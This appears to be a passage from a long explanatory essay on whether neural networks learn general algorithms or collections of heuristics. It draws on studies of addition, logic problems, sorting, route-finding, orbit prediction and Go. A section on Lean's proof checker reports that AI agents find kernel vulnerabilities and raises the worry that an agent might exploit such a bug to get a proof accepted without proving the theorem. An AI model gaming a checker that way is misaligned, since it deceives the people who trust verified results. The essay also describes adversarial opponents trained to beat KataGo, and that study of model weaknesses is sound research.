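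The proof resembles the earlier count of programs of at most B bits. A short program for recognising primes exists, and Chatterjee and Sudijono show how to turn it into a network with a short description. Suppose that description takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> networks have descriptions that short. Any of them that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits 70,000 random examples with probability below 0.99<sup>70,000</sup>. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of any of these inaccurate networks fitting all the examples is less than 1 in 10,000. The shortest network that fits is therefore almost certainly right on at least 99% of inputs.

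Few numbers are prime, so a low error rate alone is not impressive. Among numbers up to a trillion, a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 4% of the time. Chatterjee and Sudijono's bound becomes informative when n is well above (ln N)<sup>2</sup> times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Here, (ln N)<sup>2</sup> is about 760.

This is good evidence that compact solutions generalise, but it doesn't establish that training finds them. Gradient descent does not search for the shortest description, so experiments with networks trained to minimise description length don't show what ordinary training finds. The bound also concerns average error on numbers up to N, so it allows rare mistakes and doesn't cover larger numbers.

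### When the general procedure loses

In grokking, longer training replaces memorisation with a general procedure. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task in which longer training can do the reverse. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, ten in this case, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The network had to predict the next state.

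One way to predict the next state is to count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This works for any chain, including new ones. The other way is to identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use its stored probabilities. This memorising method fails on new chains, but it predicts better on the training chains because it takes fewer observations to identify a known chain than to estimate the probabilities of an unknown one.

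With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised. With between about 94 and about 7,000, they first learned the general method and later switched to memorisation. With more than about 7,000, they should keep the general method however long they train, though that threshold is an estimate extrapolated from how long the general method lasted.

The two thresholds appear to have different causes. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race in which the circuit that becomes useful first takes over and slows the other's development. When they slowed the learning of the general circuit, this threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, it rose about tenfold. At 94 chains, among networks that differed only in their random starting points, some learned the general method early and the rest never did. The upper threshold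 seems to reflect capacity, since a network that memorises has to store the probabilities for every chain.

The general method is the compact one at any K, so compactness alone does not explain these results. Training favoured it when memorising was too slow or needed too much storage, and diverse data made both more likely. This is encouraging for developers with large and varied datasets, but training on diverse chains would not penalise an ensemble of heuristics that also works on nearly all new chains.

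### Simple for which network?

Simplicity also depends on how one measures it. Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language, although switching languages lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator. For a neural network, the architecture plays a similar part. Chatterjee and Sudijono's measure describes a repeated block of parameters by writing it once with the number of repetitions, so a network with twenty copies of the carrying step is only slightly more complex than a network with one. Weight decay penalises every copy, so the same procedure can count as complex under that measure.

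Research that Chatterjee and Sudijono cite suggests that different networks have different biases. Some networks trained on functions of yes-or-no inputs favour the polynomial of lowest degree that fits. If the right answer is yes only when two inputs are both 1, and the first input is 1 in every training example, such a network learns to copy the second input. That rule is simpler than the right one, but it gives the wrong answer when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. A common conjecture is that transformers handle longer inputs well on tasks with a short program in RASP, a language designed to imitate a transformer's operations. Even then, a simpler solution can generalise worse, as it did in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments.

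Architecture also affects whether a network learns rare cases. If a network has separate parameters for each carry rule, the eleventh rule corrects only a tiny share of random sums. Training strengthens that rule in proportion to this share, while weight decay shrinks its parameters at every step. If a rule adds more to the weight-decay penalty than it takes off the average loss, the total loss is lower without it, so weight decay can remove the last few rules as well as memorised answers. A network that uses the same parameters for every column avoids this, because every carry in the data trains the same rule.

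### Slow convergence and lost solutions

Gradient descent can take a very long time to reach the rule it favours, even when that rule is exactly the right one. For linear rules, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the remaining distance to the maximum-margin rule generally shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

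György and colleagues tested this on the "at least" comparison. They chose small training sets for which the maximum-margin rule was exactly right, so the only question was how soon training would reach it. The learned rule did become exact, but so late that they plotted training time on an exponential scale. They suggest that more aggressive step sizes may help, though nobody knows whether this would work for large language models.

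Training can also destroy an exact solution that is already in place. György and colleagues' example comes from a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, in which a transformer that began with exact weights for a logic problem lost the solution after further training with the usual next-token objective.

Comparing two-bit numbers shows how this can happen. One rule gives the first digit of each number a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, subtracts the right number's weighted sum from the left's, and outputs "at least" if the result is 0 or more. This rule is correct for every pair. It is then trained on only two comparisons, 3 with 2 and 2 with 3 (11 with 10 and 10 with 11 in binary). It already gets both right, with results of 1 and −1, but the cross-entropy loss is still above zero because the answers could be more confident. The first digits are equal in both comparisons, so gradient descent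 increases the second digit's weight and doesn't change the first's. Once the second digit's weight reaches 2, the rule wrongly outputs "at least" when comparing 1 with 2, even though the training loss has fallen at every step and both training answers have stayed right.

Training would have left the exact weights unchanged under a loss that only counts wrong answers, or under the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the right answer outscores the others by a fixed margin. But counting wrong answers gives gradient descent no direction to follow, and György and colleagues consider the hinge loss a poor fit for next-token prediction, where the network chooses among many possible tokens.

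## The view that the difference is one of degree or does not matter

Whether training favours general algorithms is worth asking only if networks that have one really differ from networks that don't, and if the difference has consequences. Some people deny that there is a boundary between heuristics and algorithms, because enough heuristics, suitably combined, are an algorithm. Others accept the boundary but see no reason to care whether a network has learned a general algorithm, as long as its answers are right.

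### Everything as a bag of heuristics

The 2024 essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, which proposes the heuristics hypothesis, defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data. Its examples are Boolean, arithmetic and lookup functions.

A heuristic in this sense can be correct in every case. "Add these two digits and the carry" is local, simple and arithmetic, so carrying is a bag of heuristics by definition. So is the table of a million sums, because each lookup is a heuristic too. Part of the disagreement is therefore only about terminology.

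A discussion among the essay's readers suggests that the choice between the two descriptions can matter little. They were discussing shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so that a shift of one turns "stay" into "tubz". The language model GPT-4 tends to decode small shifts better than large ones, but it also does well at 13, the shift people use most often. One reader took this as evidence of a general but error-prone procedure, helped by some memorisation at 13. The essay's writer suggested a heuristic that moves a letter by one place, which the network can repeat only a limited number of times. On both accounts, accuracy should fall as the shift grows, and the writer granted that such a chain of heuristics might count as an algorithm.

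The essay's writer concedes that basically anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, so the hypothesis fits every possible result. According to the writer, the part that experiments could refute is the claim that people will be able to understand the pieces. A reader objected that this claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer made of easily understood logic gates is not itself easy to understand. The reader suggested limits that would give the hypothesis some content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below, or to take in and put out at most 30 bits. The writer preferred to do more experiments before committing to any limit.

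Such limits would make the hypothesis testable, but they could easily misclassify heuristics and general algorithms. The whole table of three-digit sums has 20 bits of input and 11 bits of output, so it would pass the 30-bit limit as a single heuristic. The fifth carry rule depends on five columns and would fail the other limit, although the full list of carry rules is a general algorithm.

The opposite claim, that a network implements an algorithm, can be just as empty. Researchers support it by matching states of the network to steps of the algorithm and checking that changing a state has the effect the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem whose proof in effect shows how to construct such a match for any suitable algorithm, if the match may be complicated enough. According to the paper, these matches are genuine in a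 precise sense but probably do not all explain anything. Both claims therefore need a restriction on what counts as satisfying them.

### One description for every size

Complexity theory offers a restriction that was developed for a similar problem with logic circuits. A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates such as AND and OR, and it accepts inputs of only one size. Adding numbers of any length therefore takes a family of circuits, one for each number of digits n. If each circuit can be chosen independently, a family can even do what no program can, such as report whether the n-th computer program ever halts, because each circuit can have the right answer built in. Complexity theorists exclude these cases by requiring *uniformity*, meaning that a single program can write out the circuit for every n.

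A large set of separate rules can be a general algorithm if the rules are uniform, meaning that one short description covers them all. A carry-lookahead circuit for 20-digit numbers needs 210 carry rules, one for each pair of columns between which a carry might travel. Someone who examined the rules one at a time would see only local checks, but a single sentence can describe all of them, whether the numbers have 20 digits or 2,000. The local rules that researchers have found in a network trained on the board game Othello could conceivably also have a short common description.

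But all three of the original adders are uniform. A short program can write out the table for any n by doing every sum. Another can write out the range, last-digit and remainder rules, because the same scheme works for numbers of any length. Theorists usually also require the program to finish within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and this excludes both the table and the ensemble. For 20-digit numbers, the table has 10<sup>40</sup> entries and the ensemble needs about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> range rules, and both numbers grow about a hundredfold with each extra digit.

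That requirement sharply separates carrying from its two rivals, but the distinction is between procedures and doesn't guarantee the right function. The ten-rule adder also meets the requirement, because a short program can write it out for any n, even though the adder still loses long carries.

The criterion is also hard to apply to a single network that accepts inputs of one size. Any circuit belongs to some uniform family, since the program that writes the family could contain that one circuit in full. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) has a definition for single programs instead. A program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

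size(A) ≤ f(size(P)),

where f sets how much shorter the algorithm must be. If f is the square root, a network of a billion bits needs an algorithm of at most about 32,000 bits. The paper argues that one should not expect generic parameter settings to admit any such algorithm, so finding one would be informative. Yet nothing in the definition favours the square root over, say, a tenth of the size. For single networks, those who see a difference of degree have a good case.

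### Reusing the same parts

A general algorithm handles inputs of any size with a finite set of instructions, so it has to reuse some of them. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a network can add binary numbers with small templates that each handle only a few bits. Some templates add the bits in a column, others pass a carry to the next column, and the network alternates between the two operations.

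To add 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, first add each column separately, which gives 10 and a carry from the right-hand column. Moving the carry one column left leaves 10 + 10 to add. Adding these columns gives 00 and a carry from the left-hand column, and moving that carry left gives 100, which is 4. Adding two ℓ-bit numbers takes at most 2ℓ steps. No single template can add two numbers, but together the templates reproduce a standard adding circuit, so in this case the simple rules combined are an algorithm.

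The carrying system is distinctive because the same entry works in any column, including columns further left than any in the training data. Counting how many inputs each part helps with misses this kind of reuse. In the table of three-digit sums, each entry serves one pair. In the ensemble, a range rule serves up to 225 pairs, a last-digit rule 10,000 and a remainder rule about 111,000. In the carrying system, the entry for 7 + 7 is used for fewer than 30,000 of the million pairs, so by this count a remainder rule is reused more.

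Even reuse across columns isn't essential to a general algorithm. A carry-lookahead chip has separate gates for each column, and a network that computes everything in parallel may need separate copies too. Reuse is good evidence of a general algorithm, but its absence is only weak evidence against one.

### How quickly a network learns something else

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes distinguishing algorithms by how quickly a network learns related mappings, which doesn't require finding the parts. Suppose a network turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add 2, add 1 and double the result, or have memorised four answers. No input can distinguish the first two, because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are the same function, but Morrison expects networks that use them to learn related mappings at different speeds.

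If the network computes 2x + 2, it needs one adjustment to learn 4x + 2 and two to learn 4x + 4. If it computes 2(x + 1), it needs one adjustment to learn 4(x + 1), which equals 4x + 4, but two to learn 4x + 2, which it would have to compute as 4(x + ½). A network that memorised the four answers must change all of them in both cases.

Morrison trained two small networks on 2x + 2 from different starting parameters and then retrained them on six other mappings. The first was faster at learning mappings such as 4x + 4 and 8x + 8, and the second at mappings such as 4x + 2 and 8x + 2. Morrison infers that the first network does not implement 2x + 2 and the second does not implement 2(x + 1). The demonstration is small. By this criterion, which algorithm a network implements also depends on its learning rule and its training data, a consequence Morrison calls surprising.

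The criterion gives the expected ranking of the three adders if the new task is a + b + 1. The carrying system needs one change, which is to start with a carry of 1 in the last column. The ensemble has to shift all 4,598 rules, and the table needs a million new entries. But suppose the new task is to add an extra 900 whenever both numbers are between 120 and 134. The ensemble then needs to change only one range rule, because adding 900 affects neither the last digit nor the remainder on division by 3. The table needs 225 new entries, and the carrying system needs an exception that looks at both numbers as a whole.

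So the result depends on which tasks count as related. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* similarly appeals to new versions of a task in its example of children who compare pairs of objects. If the children have learned a general rule for shapes, they should also succeed when some of the objects are arrows. If they fail, the original test did not measure the competence it was meant to measure. This is a sensible test of generality, but someone has to decide in advance that arrows are a fair extension of the task and an extra 900 is not.

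### The machine that looks up every reply

Much of this depends on size, and philosophers have long argued about whether it should. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that converses by teletype for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so a large team could in principle record every one in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds the recordings that match the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies would be sensible whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

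Block roughly estimates the number of conversations at 10<sup>1500</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument works even if the machine is only logically possible, because it is meant to refute a definition of intelligence as simply a capacity for sensible replies.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses other writers' reply to arguments of this kind. A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so one that could pass for a person would not fit in the observable universe. To explain how a compact program could do the same, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, an enormous difference in size is a difference in kind. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to say that compactness could make a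 program intelligent.

Block had already replied to a version of it. Anyone who adds a condition on size has conceded that what happens inside a system matters, which was Block's main point. They must also say whether the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a machine much like Block's may meet the condition for short conversations, just as a lookup table for three-digit sums is small enough to be practical. But people may not meet the stricter condition either, since human thinking may only postpone exponential growth.

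In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) challenges the example by arguing that the table need not come from a team of writers. If researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, a computer could transform it into the table automatically. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott sees no reason to grant intelligence to one and deny it to the other. Likewise, if someone ran the carrying method on a million pairs of numbers and stored the results, the carrying would still have taken place, but before the lookup.

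This is a fair point about where the answers came from. It matters less when a four-digit sum comes up, because the stored table has no entry for it and the carrying method still works. McDermott allows for this by saying that the table has the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. Someone who only adds three-digit numbers would get the same answers from both.

### Being right on the inputs one meets

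The case for ignoring the difference is strong when mistakes cost little and the inputs resemble the training data. A company that used the ten-rule adder for a billion random 20-digit sums a day would get about one wrong every two days. If each mistake cost $1,000, the expected cost would be 45 cents per million sums, and finding a better adder might well cost more.

György and colleagues accept that fixing failures as benchmarks reveal them may eventually remove every mistake that matters in practice. Their main reply is that people are giving AI systems more freedom to act, and even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. If a wrong sum cost a trillion dollars, the ten-rule adder's expected cost would be about $450 per sum. They add that the designers of a flawless system would not have to decide which failures are acceptable.

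Some tasks may not need exactness, but this shows that an error rate means little unless we know the consequences of an error. The rate also stops holding if someone seeks out the sums the network gets wrong.

### Checking each answer

A better argument that the difference does not matter is that people can often check the answers. Finding the factors of 1,591 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 43 by 37 to check them. Similarly, Aaronson explains that finding a mathematical proof may be intractable, but a computer can quickly check whether each line follows from the lines before it. If a system releases only answers that pass an exact check, a poor finder slows it down but does not let wrong answers through. A finder that is right 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, needs 100 attempts on average to find a correct answer.

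The outstanding example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein, one of the mathematicians who ran their own checks, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

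Establishing any of this did not require knowing how Claude works. The theorem would be equally certain whether Claude contained a general procedure for mathematical reasoning or an immense ensemble of heuristics. The difference could still affect whether Claude finds the next proof, but if Claude failed, the result would be no proof rather than a false theorem.

This approach moves the need for exactness to the checker. Suppose a finder is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct proof but also one wrong proof in a thousand. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 1,000 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted proofs are wrong. That share could be much higher if the finder looks for whatever the checker will accept.

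Lean's developers faced this problem in 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the kernel, the small program that checks proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls the worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked to. The developers responded by building a checker called con-leche and proving that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Their proof covers every possible input, as György and colleagues want for learned systems.

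Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero. The post also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. The formal statement was not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

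### Tasks without a checker

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. Confirming a sum completely more or less means doing it again, so the checker needs a general algorithm for addition. A partial check can still be useful. When the ten-rule adder gets a 20-digit sum wrong, it loses one carry, which makes the answer too small by a power of ten. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so comparing the answer's remainder with the one expected from the two inputs catches all these mistakes. But the same check would accept 342 as the answer to 127 + 197, because 342 differs from the correct answer, 324, by a multiple of 9.

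Confirming that a network is correct on every input is even harder than checking each answer. György and colleagues note that confirming a network's comparisons of m-bit numbers might require testing all 2<sup>2m</sup> pairs, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 50-bit numbers. They hope researchers will find formal methods that avoid this, and argue that exactness is a worthwhile goal even when nobody can confirm that a network has achieved it.

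For other tasks, a formal checker can't work on the input directly, because it comes from a sensor or is in ordinary language. Another system must first translate it into symbols, and even a perfect checker will confirm conclusions drawn from a bad translation. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system for translating mathematics into formal language that was right 76% of the time on problems like those in its training data and 46% of the time on others. Newer systems are probably better, but the translator is still a learned component that has to be right. Training examples may also be harder to find outside mathematics.

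The question of what a network has learned is hardest to dismiss when the rules are definite but the input is in ordinary language, as when a network calculates an insurance payout from a claim and a policy. A program can check the arithmetic, but it can't check whether the network was right to treat a burst pipe as flood damage.

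## Whether tests on other inputs can tell the two apart

An insurer that can't check each of a network's payouts can still test the network beforehand on claims unlike those in its training data. In an *out-of-distribution test* like this, the inputs have different probabilities than in training, but the correct rule stays the same. A network that has learned the rule will pass, while one that relies on heuristics suited to the training claims may fail. Such tests have exposed faults in many networks that looked perfect on ordinary held-out tests, but only when someone thought of the right inputs or built a program that could find them.

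### Long carries

The k-rule adder was a made-up example, but some trained networks behave much like it. The Neural GPU is a small network that repeats the same operations, more times for longer inputs. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), which introduced it, reported that it learned binary multiplication and made no mistakes on numbers far longer than those in training, up to about 2,000 bits, the longest its developers could test.

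Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested networks on inputs that almost never occur in random tests. The networks were trained on 20-digit numbers and got more than 99% of random sums of 100-digit numbers right, but most of them failed when a carry had to travel far. For 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random seed, they measured how long a carry had to be before half the answers were wrong. The length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Random tests rarely include such sums, because a carry passes through seven columns in a row in only about one in 240,000 sums of two 100-digit numbers.

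Including sums with long carries in the training data helped only up to the training length. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not of 30. About 5.5% of the 1,121 networks handled carries of at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. The Neural GPU uses the same parameters for every column. Such reuse is typical of carrying, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will carry reliably.

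A network that was nearly perfect at multiplying random 100-digit numbers could also multiply 2 by 2, but not when 99 zeros were added in front of each 2. With these zeros, one network got 38 of the 100 single-digit products wrong. Different networks failed on different products, so combining several networks would remove these errors. Combining them wouldn't help with long carries, because Price and colleagues found that all the networks failed on those.

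### The same problems with other probabilities

An out-of-distribution test can consist entirely of inputs that training could have included, none of them longer than the training inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using BERT, a language model from 2018, and SimpleLogic, a set of small logic problems in simple English.

Each problem in SimpleLogic has some facts, some rules and a question. For example, if Alice is kind and tall, anyone kind is brave, and anyone brave and tall is calm, is Alice calm? *Forward chaining* is a general algorithm for these problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are known to hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. In the example, the first round adds that Alice is brave and the second adds that she is calm, so the problem has a reasoning depth of two. SimpleLogic problems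 have depths from zero to six.

Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first did one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem, so lack of capacity would not explain a trained BERT's failure.

They then generated training problems in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The answers-first method randomly assigns true or false to each statement, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. Each dataset had 560,000 examples, 80,000 for each depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get 50%.

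| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

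Training on both datasets did not solve the problem, though it seemed to at first. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell almost to the level of guessing.

BERT used the number of rules as one clue. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often yes when there are many rules. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was yes 92.7% of the time. Forward chaining never uses this count. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems and discarded some, so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 of them. BERT trained on the remaining problems got 68.1% of the deepest answers-first problems right, up from 57.3%.

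That is better but still poor, so BERT must have used other clues. Some of these are combinations of simple counts. For example, among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, the answer was yes 99.1% of the time. Balancing the answers for that one combination would take at least 56 times as many problems. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would not help either, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules.

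These scores are weak evidence about current language models, which are far larger than BERT and can write out intermediate steps before they answer. They are still relevant because the network did not learn a method that worked under another distribution, even though its training distribution covered every possible problem.

### Two ways to sort

In SimpleLogic, different training data led to different faults, but Gatmiry and colleagues found that the same can happen with identical data. They trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, usually between 1 and 256. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer to select which items in the input to use. The networks saw the same lists in the same order and differed only in their starting parameters. After training, they sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

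Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the attention in the second layer, an intervention called an *ablation*. Some networks still sorted perfectly, but accuracy fell to about zero in almost all the others. They call a network single-stage if it works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it doesn't. The two-stage networks remained almost perfect on longer lists, even those containing all 256 numbers, but the single-stage networks did not.

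The difference comes from the gaps between numbers. To sort a list, these networks repeatedly look for the next larger number, which is on average about 15 higher when 16 numbers are spread over 1 to 256. Two-stage networks correctly sort a shuffled run of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116, but single-stage networks fail, even though the list is the same length as those in training. A random draw gives such a run about once in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> lists, and training used about 250 million, so an ordinary held-out test would never include one. Small gaps are common in longer lists. With 64 numbers the average gap is about 4, and with 256 every gap is 1. The longer lists therefore largely tested whether a network could handle small gaps.

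In two-stage networks, it seems that the first layer handles most small gaps and the second layer handles most large ones. The first layer also appears to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. On inputs eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave noticeable attention to about 3 numbers at a time, compared with almost 9 in a single-stage network.

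When Gatmiry and colleagues left a wide enough gap between two neighbouring numbers, every network failed, which suggests that even the two-stage networks had not learned a general algorithm for sorting, although they usually coped with wider gaps than the others. Longer lists can't reveal this fault, because they make wide gaps rarer.

Counting stages doesn't reliably predict how well a network handles longer lists either. In one set of networks with two attention heads per layer, every network was single-stage and sorted longer lists correctly. When the task was to find the smallest of 16 numbers, the pattern reversed, and single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists but common in long ones. Single-stage networks did better on such lists, but worse on some lists with repeated numbers.

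Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which kind of sorting network they got by slightly changing the size of the starting parameters. When both layers started with parameters of the same typical size, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting parameters 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero. Both kinds of network were consistent with the training examples.

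### Directions through Manhattan

Researchers often test a network that produces long sequences by checking whether each next step is allowed. This can be a very weak test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

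Three transformers were trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third from 91 million random routes. Given new pairs of start and destination, all three almost always chose a legal next turn, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid.

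To test whether the networks tracked location, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same turns are possible from there, so a network should accept the same continuations after both routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained with altered distances 0.05, and the one trained on random routes 0.50. The random-route network's scores were 0.99 or higher on the opposite test, which measured whether it accepted different continuations at different places.

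These differences mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. With 10% of turns replaced, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its trips, while the random-route network completed all of its trips. With 75% replaced, the random-route network completed about half.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-route network's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and needed flyovers to connect them. A network with a correct map that made occasional errors might also produce a strange drawing, so they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This comparison can distinguish occasional errors from a faulty map, which an error rate alone can't do.

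Some of the weakness was due to short training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on the random routes for six passes instead of one. It scored 0.65 on the test with two routes to the same place. When random legal turns replaced 75% of its own, it completed 85% of trips, compared with 74% in the earlier study. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the results rose to 0.71 and 95%. The real map would score 1.00 and 100%, so both networks still had faults.

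### Orbits and forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. On new systems, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

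They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to find the formula that best matched its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In three of them the force depended on one of the masses and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly gave Newton's law every time.

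This suggests that the network had no single law of force that it could apply to the new task, though its predicted orbits could still have been correct. The simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse of the kind Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton. A network that had learned a general method for continuing ellipses would predict every orbit correctly without computing a force. No further test on orbits could distinguish that method from Newton's, so the researchers had to change the task, as Morrison did with 2x + 2.

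A new task brings its own difficulties. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network given only positions may have little information about that mass, which the force depends on. The comparison model received that information directly. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 another group did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

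### Opponents that search for failures

In all these studies, the researchers had to guess where a network might fail. They could instead train a second network to search for failures, which is a practical way to look for the worst case rather than measure average performance.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The first opponent made KataGo pass too early when it played without looking ahead. They patched that fault and trained another opponent, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without looking ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which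 KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against an unpatched KataGo that examined ten million positions per move, it still won 72% of games.

No program plays perfect Go, so a lost game proves little by itself. These losses are informative because the opponents play badly and lose to human amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring method and used it to beat several leading programs. Despite its strength, KataGo seems to have had no general method for judging whether a ring of stones was safe.

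Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent, but after some retraining, with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, that opponent won 92% of games. Another opponent beat a version from December 2023 in 91% of games by a method that didn't involve rings.
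- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an opponent took turns to train against each other. The final program beat the opponents from earlier rounds. A new opponent trained with less than 5% of its computation won 81% of games, again with a ring.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer trained to professional level. Opponents beat it with rings as well.

The new rings differed from the old ones in size, shape and the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human player. Training against one set of rings seems to have protected KataGo against similar ones, much as an extra carry rule protects the k-rule adder against slightly longer carries. The defences still had some effect, since newly trained opponents were less able to win when KataGo searched further ahead. The newest version of KataGo tested dates from May 2024, so later ones may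 do better.

### Simple tasks for large models

Large language models have sometimes failed on tasks that people find easy. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that can become longer without becoming harder to understand, such as counting words, evaluating logical formulas and planning trips. OpenAI's o1 counted six different words almost perfectly in short passages, but its accuracy fell below 40% in much longer ones.

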